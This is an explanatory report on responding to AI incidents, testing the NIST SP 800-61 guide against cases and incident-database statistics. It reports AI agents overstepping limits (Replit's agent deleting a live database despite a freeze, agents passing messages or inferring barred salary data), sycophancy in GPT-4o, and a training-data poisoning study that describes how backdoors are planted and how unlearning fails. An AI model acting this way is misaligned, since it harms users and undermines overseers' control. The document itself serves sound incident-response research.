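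The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). If the attack worked, the trained model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

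The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Previous researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

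The result means the cause can be extremely hard for a response team to find. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about the same length, there were roughly 155 million of them, or about 620,000 for every poisoned one. The team would also need a reason to look, because the model behaves normally for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

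The backdoor in the experiment produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and easy to measure. A backdoor that made an agent steal files might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe before release. They describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive.

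### Retraining and unlearning

The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the bad data, much as a team might wipe an infected computer and rebuild it. Researchers judge cheaper methods by this standard. The repaired model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the data to be forgotten, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) explains. But *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining "prohibitively expensive" for models with billions or trillions of weights. The team also has to know which data to remove. A large developer that trains new models regularly may contain the fault in the current model and remove its cause from the next one, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

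A cheaper option is to continue training the faulty model on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this on a model that switched from English to German when its input contained a trigger. The backdoor slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They think clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

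Clean data can also make poisoning worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that have little or no effect on their own but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German, but adding clean ones made the effect stronger. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the behaviour to the task in general, while clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, strengthen the link to the trigger. The experiment mixed both kinds of data in one round of training, so it doesn't show that cleaning up an already poisoned model would backfire. Still, a team can't assume that adding clean data always weakens a backdoor.

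Machine unlearning tries to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A hospital might use it if a model had memorised a patient's record. The results so far are fragile. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly removed information by rephrasing a question, translating it or adding a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct method, which uses only the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can change how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it, as *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes.

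Experiments on the models' internals give this explanation some support. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), researchers copied internal signals from an original model into its unlearned version, and the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove came back. This alone proves little, because the copied signals might have supplied the knowledge. But a signal computed from the unlearned model alone also recovered part of the missing knowledge. One unlearning method held up better than another.

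Even if the patient's record is thoroughly removed from the model, it could still be in the chatbot's memory or in a document the chatbot searches. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing a model is not enough to show that information is gone from such places, or that it won't return after later updates. Most research on unlearning concerns knowledge, and a habit such as flattery may be easier or harder to remove. For now, it is safer to treat unlearning as containment than as eradication.

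### When there is no good version to restore

Replit's customer could restore his deleted database because a good copy existed. An AI system sometimes has no good version to restore, because every earlier version has the same flaw. A company that discovers its hiring model rates women lower may find that last year's model was trained on the same biased decisions. If a base model's training data was poisoned, every product built on that model may have inherited the flaw.

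Nelson and colleagues advise checking a backup before using it. For a model, this means testing the old version for the fault that made the company withdraw the new one. If the old version fails, the company can go back to working without AI, for example by having people read job applications. Human review is slower and may be just as biased, since the model learned from human decisions.

A developer also can't restore a good state once a faulty model's weights are public. It can release a corrected version, but it can't control the copies people have already downloaded. Old versions of ordinary software stay in use too, but their users normally want the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. Somebody who uses an open model to write scam messages has a reason to keep the version with weak safeguards.

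In other cases, fully restoring the system doesn't repair the harm it did to people. Detroit's police could have deleted the false face-recognition match within minutes, but that would not have undone the night Robert Williams spent in custody. Rolling back GPT-4o didn't help anyone who had already acted on its bad advice. In Fortune (2025), Willison worried that people might make major life decisions based on answers meant only to make them feel good.

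### What redress would add

The 2012 guide's closest match to these cases is its "not recoverable" level, which covers incidents such as the publication of stolen data. It tells the team to launch an investigation and, for the people whose data was stolen, suggests at most a plan to alert them. The 2025 edition adds that organisations should notify affected third parties as laws and contracts require, and explain publicly what they are doing to recover and prevent a repeat.

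A warning is useful when people can use it to protect themselves. Someone who learns that a thief has their bank details can cancel their card. A warning can also help after an AI failure, because a rejected job applicant can't challenge a decision without knowing that a faulty model made it. But most people affected by such a decision need someone else to fix the mistake.

Redress would mean identifying the people affected, reversing wrong decisions, correcting records and paying compensation where reversal is impossible. Air Canada could have offered refunds to any other passengers who had received the same false promise. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the government had to set up a separate scheme to compensate parents, years after the harm began.

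Harm is much harder to redress when it is spread across many people. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and neither of its accounts of the incident mentions trying to find those who had received dangerous advice. Finding them would have meant searching a vast number of private conversations, and OpenAI still wouldn't have known who had acted on the advice. Notifying everyone who had chatted during those few days would have been more practical.

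The security team controls the evidence that lawyers and managers need to compensate people harmed by an AI failure. If the team deletes the logs after restoring the system, nobody may be able to work out which applicants the faulty model rejected. The team can reasonably leave compensation to others and move on to the next incident, but it should at least preserve a list of affected people and give it to someone with the power to help them.

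An organisation could add a review of every affected decision to the current guide without changing its structure. Nelson and colleagues let each organisation set the criteria for declaring a recovery over, so a company could refuse to close an incident until it had finished that review. They also define eradication as "mitigating an incident's effects", which could include effects on people, although all their examples are technical.

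### Testing whether a fix worked

The 2012 guide recommends meeting within several days of the end of a major incident to discuss what happened and how to prevent a repeat. For an ordinary security flaw, the team can usually prove at that meeting that it fixed the flaw, because it has rerun the same attack against the repaired software and the attack failed. The software may still have other flaws.

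A model's answers vary, so the same check proves much less. After OpenAI's rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god and got a sober reply, which was encouraging but was only one trial.

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that its repaired chatbot gets fewer than 1 in 100 doses wrong. It needs to run enough trials without an error that a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would be unlikely to match the result. The chance of such a chatbot completing *n* independent trials without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent, a common limit, at 299 trials. For low failure rates, the number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the rate.

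| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One trial without a failure, like CNN's, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The numbers in the table assume that no trial fails. If one does, the hospital needs 473 trials in all to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

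The calculation works only if the trials resemble real use. Patients misspell the names of medicines and leave out their age, so 299 tidy questions written by a pharmacist would prove less than the table suggests. The calculation is even less useful against attackers, who search for the rare wording that makes the system fail. The trials also have to measure the right thing. Repeating OpenAI's original tests would not have revealed sycophancy, because they didn't measure it.

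Microsoft therefore recommends sustained testing under varied conditions and close monitoring after each stage of a repair. The hospital's final report would be more useful if it stated how many questions staff tested, where the questions came from and how many answers were wrong, instead of just calling the fault "fixed".

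## Classifying recorded AI incidents with the NIST fields

One part of the NIST guide may cover a failure that another part misses. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, caused no cybersecurity incident, but the airline could contain the problem much as a security team would. Coding each case on every field makes it easier to see how the parts work together.

The eight cases below were chosen to cover the eight failure types, one each, so the number of fields that fit does not measure how often the NIST fields suit AI incidents in general. Four of the cases are familiar: Tay, Air Canada's chatbot, the Dutch benefits model and the Replit deletion. A fifth, the leak, is the invented support chatbot that shows one customer another customer's address. The other three are new.

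### Cruise, Arup and Google's search results

The physical accident is Incident 726 in the AI Incident Database. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, reports that Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes Cruise's exit from the market to the collision. Another driver caused the first impact, and the AI failure was that the taxi moved again with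 a person trapped under it. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the taxi.

The misuse case is a fraud against Arup, an engineering firm, in early 2024. *Multi million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*, an article by the law firm Stewarts, describes how an employee received an email and then joined a video call with several people. One of them was a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of Arup's chief financial officer. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong and discovered the fraud only after contacting headquarters.

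The fraudsters took $25 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. That is more than a third of Arup's $66 million profit for the financial year to March 2023, as reported in ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*. But Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025), "None of our systems were compromised and there was no data affected." He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that the criminals deceived a person rather than attacking the company's computers.

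Allmendinger and colleagues describe a November 2024 record of harm that builds up over many small decisions. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Ranking an outlet a few places lower in one search hardly matters, but doing so across millions of searches can threaten its income.

### Eight cases on six fields

The coding uses the narrow reading of the 2025 definition, and the vectors and impact factors of 2012. It takes the viewpoint of the organisation that ran the AI system. Arup is the exception, because the company did not say which tool the fraudsters had used. The marks mean the following:

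- **Fits**: the guide has a value that describes the case without stretching.
- **Partly**: a value applies only with some stretching, or it leaves out the main harm.
- **No**: no value applies, or the correct value suggests that nothing much happened and no other impact factor makes up for it.

The first table covers the definition, the vector and containment.

| Case | Security incident | Attack vector | Containment step |
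|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (attack on the AI system) | Partly: users corrupted the chatbot, but through messages Microsoft had invited | Partly: "web" is right but doesn't identify the poisoning | Fits: Microsoft switched Tay off |
| Arup (misuse) | Partly: security teams deal with such frauds, but this one harmed no system or data | Fits: impersonation | Partly: Arup could stop further payments but not the fraudsters' tool |
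| Air Canada (false output) | No: the false refund rule put no data at risk | No: nobody attacked the chatbot | Fits: the airline could correct the chatbot or switch it off |
| Dutch benefits (discriminatory decision) | No: officials had authority to use the model | No: the cause was the model's design | Partly: without the model, the harsh repayment rules would have remained |
| Cruise (physical accident) | No: nobody had interfered with the car's software or data | No: the cause was the car's own response | Fits: Cruise could take its cars off the road |
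| Support chatbot (leak, invented) | Fits: loss of confidentiality | No: there was no attack, broken rule or lost device | Fits: the company could cut off the chatbot's access to customer records |
| Replit (uninstructed action) | Partly: it depends on whether the agent lacked authority | No: even "other" requires an attack | Fits: Replit could cut off the agent's access to live data |
| Google search (harm that builds up) | No: Google was entitled to change its rankings | No: nobody attacked the search engine | Partly: Google could reverse the change, once somebody had noticed the pattern |

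The second table covers the three impact factors.

| Case | Functional impact | Information impact | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Partly: "low", for the loss of one experimental service; the racist posts don't count | Partly: "integrity loss", if what Tay had learned was proprietary information | Partly: Microsoft could restore a clean copy, but users could corrupt it again |
| Arup | No: "none", since business went on | No: "none" | Partly: "not recoverable" could describe the money, but NIST's example is published data |
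| Air Canada | No: "none", since the chatbot kept working | No: "none", since the correct policy stayed online | No: "regular", though Moffatt waited over a year for the money |
| Dutch benefits | No: "none", since the authority could have paid the families but didn't | No: "none", since no outsider saw or altered the files | Partly: "extended" suits the compensation scheme, if that counts as recovery |
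| Cruise | Partly: "high" describes the suspended taxi service, not the injury | No: "none" | Partly: "extended" describes Cruise's return to service, not the woman's recovery |
| Support chatbot | Fits: "none", since the damage is to information | Fits: "privacy breach" | Fits: "not recoverable", since the other customer has seen the address |
| Replit | Fits: "high" for this small project, until Lemkin restored the data | Fits: "integrity loss" | Fits: "regular", since Lemkin restored the data himself |
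| Google search | No: "none", since search worked for everyone | No: "none" | No: "regular", though the outlets had already lost the traffic |

Of the 48 cells, 13 fit, 14 fit partly and 21 don't fit.

| Field | Fits | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Attack vector | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Functional impact | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Information impact | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Recoverability | 2 | 4 | 2 |
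| Containment step | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The attack vector field fits the cases worst because six of the eight had no attacker. Containment fits best, since an organisation can nearly always switch its own system off. But the test for containment is lenient because it covers only whether a step exists, not what the organisation would lose by taking it or whether it would do so. In Cruise's case a regulator stepped in. Popchanovska and colleagues found that such outside pressure is common in news coverage of AI incidents. More than three-quarters of the entries they classified mention at least one restriction, legal action, financial measure or denial. Each entry rests on a single article, and the researchers did not check whether anybody carried out the reported action.

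The leak and the Replit deletion fit best. In both cases the damage was to data, and neither involved an attacker. Tay, the only attack on an AI system among the eight, fits less well because the main damage was what the chatbot said in public. So although the vector list depends on an attacker, the impact factors depend more on whether the harm affected somebody's data or services.

The total depends on which cases are chosen. If a real theft of data through EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, had replaced Tay, the number of fits would have risen from 13 to about 17. The vector would be email, the information impact would be a proprietary breach, and the stolen data would be impossible to recover.

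The count depends even more on how strictly the cells are marked. If every correct "none" or "regular" counted as a fit, 24 cells would fit instead of 13. This looser marking is reasonable for any single cell, such as Air Canada's information impact, where "none" is the right answer. But Air Canada's whole row would then count as a fit, even though its entries of "none", "none" and "regular" would also describe a day without an incident.

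### How many records concern security

No study appears to have coded AI incident records with the vectors or impact factors of SP 800-61, so nobody knows how often these fields would fit. The closest figures come from studies that use the MIT risk domains, which have one subdomain for attacks on AI systems and others for people who use AI to harm someone else.

Software did most of the classification. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes sending a Claude model two requests for each incident, one to assign the risk and cause and another to rate the severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* gives results for its current collection, and its *AI Incident Tracker* gives more detail on an earlier, smaller one. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the largest sample, in *RiskNet*. They used software to group news reports, mostly in English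 and Chinese, into incidents.

| Source | Sample | Coding | Attacks on AI systems | Intentional or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 988 incidents, undated | Language model | 8%, including privacy | 42% intentional; 29% malicious actors and misuse |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, earlier page | About 1,200 incidents, undated | Language model | Not given | 51% intentional; 35% malicious actors |
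| MIT AI Risk Initiative, current page | About 1,600 incidents | Language model | Not given | About half intentional |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 incidents, 2016–2025 | Language model trained on expert labels | 9% | 18% cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 12% fraud and manipulation |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents, January 2016 to September 2026 | Language model | Not given | 43% malicious actors and misuse |

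On these figures, fewer than one in ten records concern an attack on an AI system, but 40% to 50% involve intent. Most of the difference comes from cases like Arup's, in which criminals used AI as a tool. On the MIT initiative's earlier page, 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

The share of security incidents therefore depends mostly on how one classifies misuse. McGregor's rule, which counts misuse as a security incident if the user got past a provider's guardrails, could raise the share considerably. But the rule would be hard to apply to these records, because Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer in 1,706 of their 3,828 malicious incidents. Without knowing whose system the criminals used, one cannot tell whether it had guardrails.

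Malicious actors also accounted for a larger share of incidents in 2025 (57 per cent) than across all years (35 per cent) on the earlier MIT page. When fraud reports increase that fast, the share of every other type falls, even if the number of attacks on AI systems stays the same.

### Studies that use security categories

A few researchers have applied other security classifications to AI incidents. The most direct attempt, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), reviews 133 records that the AI Incident Database received between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and assigns every one to a category. Misuse accounts for 61 per cent, unreliable outputs for 27 per cent and supply chain problems for 5 per cent.

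The comparison between complete coverage and the NIST vectors' lower coverage is uneven. A scheme with a category for unreliable outputs can classify the Air Canada chatbot incident because its designers decided to treat false answers as a threat. NIST could achieve the same coverage by adding that category to its list, but this would not make the old vectors any more suitable.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records about AI agents and similar systems and matches them to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. All 451 records about software agents received at least one of the ten labels. The other 36 fell outside the list's scope.

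The registry also separates what happened from what researchers showed could happen. It counts the Replit deletion as real harm and EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody had documented any harm to a customer. Only 184 of the 487 records involve real harm:

| How the case came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
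| Flaw reported to the vendor or described by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an adversary therefore account for nearly half of the cases in which somebody was harmed. An organisation that prepared its agents only for attacks would be unprepared for these failures. These figures are not rates for agents in general, because Kumar and colleagues searched sources rich in security research, and they warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

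The share of records classed as security incidents can depend almost entirely on the choice of sources. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a related OWASP list on 6,639 labelled records. About 95 per cent are security incidents, because 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, which collects harms and controversies. Neither that figure nor the 8 per cent in the AI Incident Database measures the share of AI failures that are security problems.

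### News, secrecy and duplicate reports

Most of these records begin as news reports, so they are more likely to cover failures that happen in public, such as a chatbot insulting people. A company whose model leaks data to an intruder may tell only its lawyers and a regulator. Among 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Allmendinger and colleagues found only 33 that the companies had reported in their filings. When Hong Kong police first made the Arup fraud public in February 2024, they did not name the company, according to Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*.

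Uneven reporting can distort the share of security incidents in a database. Suppose 1,000 chatbots give harmful answers and 1,000 AI systems suffer security breaches. If journalists hear of one harmful answer in ten but only one breach in a hundred, a database built from press reports will hold 100 harmful answers and 10 breaches. Breaches will make up about 9 per cent of the records even though they were half of the failures.

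Failed attacks are even harder to count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail. The NIST definition of an incident includes imminent threats, so a security team's own log would contain many events that never reach a public database.

Duplicate reports have the opposite effect and inflate the counts for some incident types. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 4.87 reports per incident, and as many as 151 for one. Their first grouping method joined any two reports linked through a third, which merged more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident". They then required every report in a group to match every other. On a test set with 351 known incidents, the stricter rule produced 476, so it still counted some events more than once.

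Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with the OECD's monitor. They looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the issue in general, three individual cases remained.

Sometimes the difficulty is deciding what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Google case could be counted as one change to an algorithm, dozens of harmed news outlets or millions of search results. The share of incidents attributed to harm that builds up would be different for each count.

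### How well coders agree

Two people may label the same records differently even when they use the same categories. Researchers often measure their agreement with kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. The MIT pilot study used this kind of score.

| Study | Coders | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Two experts | 10 incidents | 0.31 on severity; 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels |
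| Zhang and colleagues | Two experts, after a language model had suggested labels | 2,285 incidents | 0.74 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | One person and a Claude model | 100 incidents | 0.92 across all labels |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two Claude models | A fixed tenth of the incidents | 0.88–0.90 on the type of risk; 0.66–0.84 on who deployed the system |
| Kumar and colleagues | A second reviewer who could see the first one's labels | 487 records | Not measured |

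The highest figures need some caution because two models from the same company may make the same mistake about a report, and experts who start from a machine's suggestions may accept some they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Good agreement among people also doesn't guarantee good machine labels. The model that Zhang and colleagues used for the full collection scored 0.58 out of 1 for subdomains on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. Their 9 per cent for attacks on AI systems is a subdomain figure, so it could be far off.

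Coders seem to agree more on what happened than on why. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders independently labeled 150 of them. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The NIST attack vector field may therefore be hard to code from news reports, because it concerns the cause. The impact factors are no easier, since newspapers seldom report how many staff a recovery needed.

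### Counts without exposure

A perfectly coded database would still not show how risky a type of AI system is. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, people may be using the system more, each use may have become more dangerous, or journalists may be reporting more of the incidents. Public health agencies face the same difficulty when they count cases of a disease, so they also estimate how many people were exposed and how many were tested.

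Self-driving cars allow a rare check on the AI Incident Database because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Incidents outside California may explain part of the mismatch, but a reader of the database would have learned very little about the number of collisions in the state.

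The database's monthly incident count stayed flat while the cars drove more, so the number of incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents. Their evidence for a falling rate is weak, however, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time if the true rate had not changed.

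The count and the risk can even move in opposite directions. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support and how many of those went badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
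| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Incident records rose sixfold, harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, and the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's ChatGPT figures to every other chatbot. They still show why a company that looks only at the incident count might conclude its safeguards were getting worse when they were improving.

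Exposure is hardest to estimate when the harm is intentional. A car company knows how far its cars have driven, but nobody knows how many employees have joined a video call with a fake executive and refused to pay. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not determine whether either was becoming more or less dangerous.

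## Proposals for extending or supplementing the guide

Most people who work on AI incident response want to keep SP 800-61 in some form. They disagree about how much of it needs changing and whether a security guide should cover harm to people.

When NIST asked how to secure AI agents, it received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed them for the Technology Policy Institute in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. NIST's own summary, AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents.

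Technology companies and trade associations, which would bear much of the cost of a new regime, wrote many of the comments. NIST also asked only about the security of agents, so the comments are weak evidence on what to do about a biased hiring model.

The choice matters even though companies follow the guide voluntarily. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST standards to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to be used in government contracts and insurance. If the guide doesn't treat false chatbot advice as an incident, a company may find it easier to argue that it had no duty to look for such advice.

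### Adding AI to the existing guide

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services makes the most conservative proposal. In the programme for NIST's May 2026 workshop, he describes AI incident response as the same planning cycle applied to new assets, people and kinds of failure.

Saul notes that a team may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, going back to an earlier model, and cutting off a collection of documents that other systems depend on. Recovery needs the engineers who know how the model was built, and they may never have taken part in an incident. He recommends writing the containment playbooks in advance and including those engineers in practice exercises.

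The best argument for this approach is that the organisation already has a trained security team with someone on duty at night. A bank that faces both ransomware and prompt injection would rather not have two teams with two procedures. The approach also works well for EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft's Copilot by sending an email, and for a support chatbot that shows one customer another's address.

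Extending the list of assets works less well when nobody's data is at risk. Saul's abstract is about cases where "the asset under attack" is a model or an agent, and adding these to the list doesn't make a wrong dose count as an incident. The Dutch tax authority could have listed its benefits model in an inventory and noted that citizenship was an input, but someone would still have had to decide that this was a problem and that the security team should act on it.

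Saul also describes SP 800-61 as a cycle of four phases, which is the 2012 model. The mistake matters little, since Nelson and colleagues let organisations use whichever life cycle suits them, but it suggests that the older edition still shapes how responders think.

### Repairing each phase

Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity keeps the life cycle but argues that agents break current plans at one point in each phase. He rejects both the view that AI is "just IT" and the view that responders should start again. The examples in this table come from earlier sections, not from Lambros.

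| Part of the response | What Lambros thinks has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The signs of trouble move into the model's reasoning | An agent writes that it will ignore a freeze on changes, before any log shows a deletion |
| Containment | The team has to restrict what an agent may do, not which part of the network it can reach | Replit's agent had working access to the live database, so the remedy was to take that access away |
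| Recovery | The team has to produce evidence for managers and auditors as well as a repaired system | OpenAI explained which release decisions had let the sycophantic GPT-4o through |
| Investigation | The organisation has to save the conditions of a failure before it happens | The hospital needs the chatbot's prompt, version and settings from the day of the wrong dose |

The point about containment is less new than it sounds, because blocking a stolen account already restricts permissions without changing the network. Agents make the job larger, since one agent may have access to many services at once. The point about detection is newer but less certain, because a model's written reasoning can reveal a plan but may not match the process that produced the action.

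Saul and Lambros agree more than their titles suggest. Both keep the old phases and want evidence collected in advance. They disagree about whether a competent team could adapt by updating its lists or would see its plan fail during an incident.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes its approach as extending existing frameworks, not replacing them, which puts it closer to Lambros than to anyone who wants a separate system. It says that frameworks such as SP 800-61 "do not adequately address situations unique to AI", such as decisions nobody can explain and behaviour nobody can stop. It also warns that a team that can't see how far a problem extends may switch off far more than it needs to.

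The institute rates an AI system on two questions. Observability is how well the team can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data. Controllability is how precisely the team can limit the damage. Together they give four situations, shown here with examples from earlier cases where possible:

| | The team can control the system | The team cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **The team can observe it** | Ideal. OpenAI came fairly close with GPT-4o, because it ran every copy and could trace the training changes. | Limited control. A developer finds a fault in a model whose weights it has already published. |
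| **The team cannot observe it** | Limited observation. Dutch officials couldn't see what had produced a family's risk score, though the authority could have stopped using the model. | Unmanaged. A clinic rents a chatbot from a supplier that will neither explain an update nor reverse it. |

This exercise is useful before an organisation buys a system, because it shows what to ask for in the contract. It is less useful for judging whether a system treats people fairly, because a benefits model could be fully observable and controllable and still serve an authority that wanted to recover as much money as possible.

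### Agents that do harm within their permissions

Neither Saul nor Lambros proposes a new definition of an incident. Anthropic (2026) argued in its comments to NIST that agents make one necessary, and gave three hypothetical examples:

- A user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and one particular person's emails. The user meant only the messages that person sent last month, but the agent deletes both groups.
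- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out what employees earn from budgets, offer letters and public information.

In each case the agent used only permissions it had, and no attacker was involved. According to Anthropic, the agent was arguably acting with lawful authority, and the harm often lies in an action rather than in the state of any data. The email example is particularly awkward because the literal wording supports what the agent did.

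Anthropic also shows that several NIST documents have the same gap. The taxonomy of attacks leaves out design flaws, the guidance on misuse covers only deliberate misuse, and the guidance on secure development covers only the period before a system goes into use. A draft of NIST's profile for generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped them. Each choice was reasonable for its own document, but as a result none of the documents covers this kind of failure.

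A weak point in the argument is that Anthropic relies on the first half of the NIST definition, the jeopardy test, and doesn't discuss the second half, under which a violation of security policy is also an incident. An agent that reconstructs salaries it was barred from seeing may well have broken such a policy. But most policies forbid opening certain files and don't forbid drawing conclusions from others, so many cases would still not count as incidents.

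Microsoft made a similar complaint about the definition, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Anthropic asked for a shared vocabulary rather than a strict test, since whether a shortcut was clever or unwanted often depends on what the user intended. The term "control incident", which US agencies introduced seven months later, supplies part of that vocabulary. It fits the calendar message well, because the operator had implicitly ruled out sending mail. It doesn't settle how to classify the deleted emails, because people could still disagree about whether the user had asked for the deletion.

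### A separate track for harm

NIST itself has gone furthest towards a second system. Raunak and Cihon plan a workstream on misuse and malfunction that would start from harm and run alongside the one on attacks.

The argument for handling the two kinds of incident separately is that they need different people. A security engineer can fix a server vulnerability, but finding everyone a faulty model turned down takes lawyers, complaints staff and someone with the authority to reverse decisions. A security team responsible for both would probably handle the model failures badly and might start to neglect security.

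With two separate tracks, a team has to know which one an incident belongs on. An assistant that forwards its owner's inbox to a stranger could belong on either until somebody finds the cause. The Japan AI Safety Institute observes that teams often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and only later trace it to the AI. That is a good reason to have one place to report problems and to divide the work after an initial review.

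If NIST does limit its harm track to national security and public safety, Air Canada's false refund rule will fall outside both workstreams.

### What the main documents add

Other organisations have written response guidance without waiting for NIST. Andrea Brennen's guidebook from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, defines an AI incident as "undesirable or unexpected behavior" that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. Brennen wants an organisation's policy to cover nine topics, including how to reproduce an incident, how to preserve affected systems as evidence, and when to watch a problem before stepping in. She lists who takes part, who decides and who is accountable as separate questions, which would help an organisation where everyone assumes that someone else is responsible for a chatbot.

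NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed it as a draft in August. NIST (2025) presents the current edition of SP 800-61 as a profile of the same framework, so an organisation should be able to use the two together under the same headings.

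The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria meant to let governments compare incidents across countries and sectors.

| Document | Scope and definition | What it adds | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's collaboration playbook | Threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system | Systems that the AI has enabled or created, as things an attack can damage | AI developers, providers and users who choose to share information |
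| Coalition for Secure AI's framework | Practical response to AI incidents | AI measures for each step, and copies of the model and its documents as evidence | Response teams |
| In-Q-Tel's guidebook | Harm or potential harm from an AI system's behaviour, deliberate or not | A containment plan for every system, and rules for reproducing failures | Named decision-makers and a separately named accountable person |
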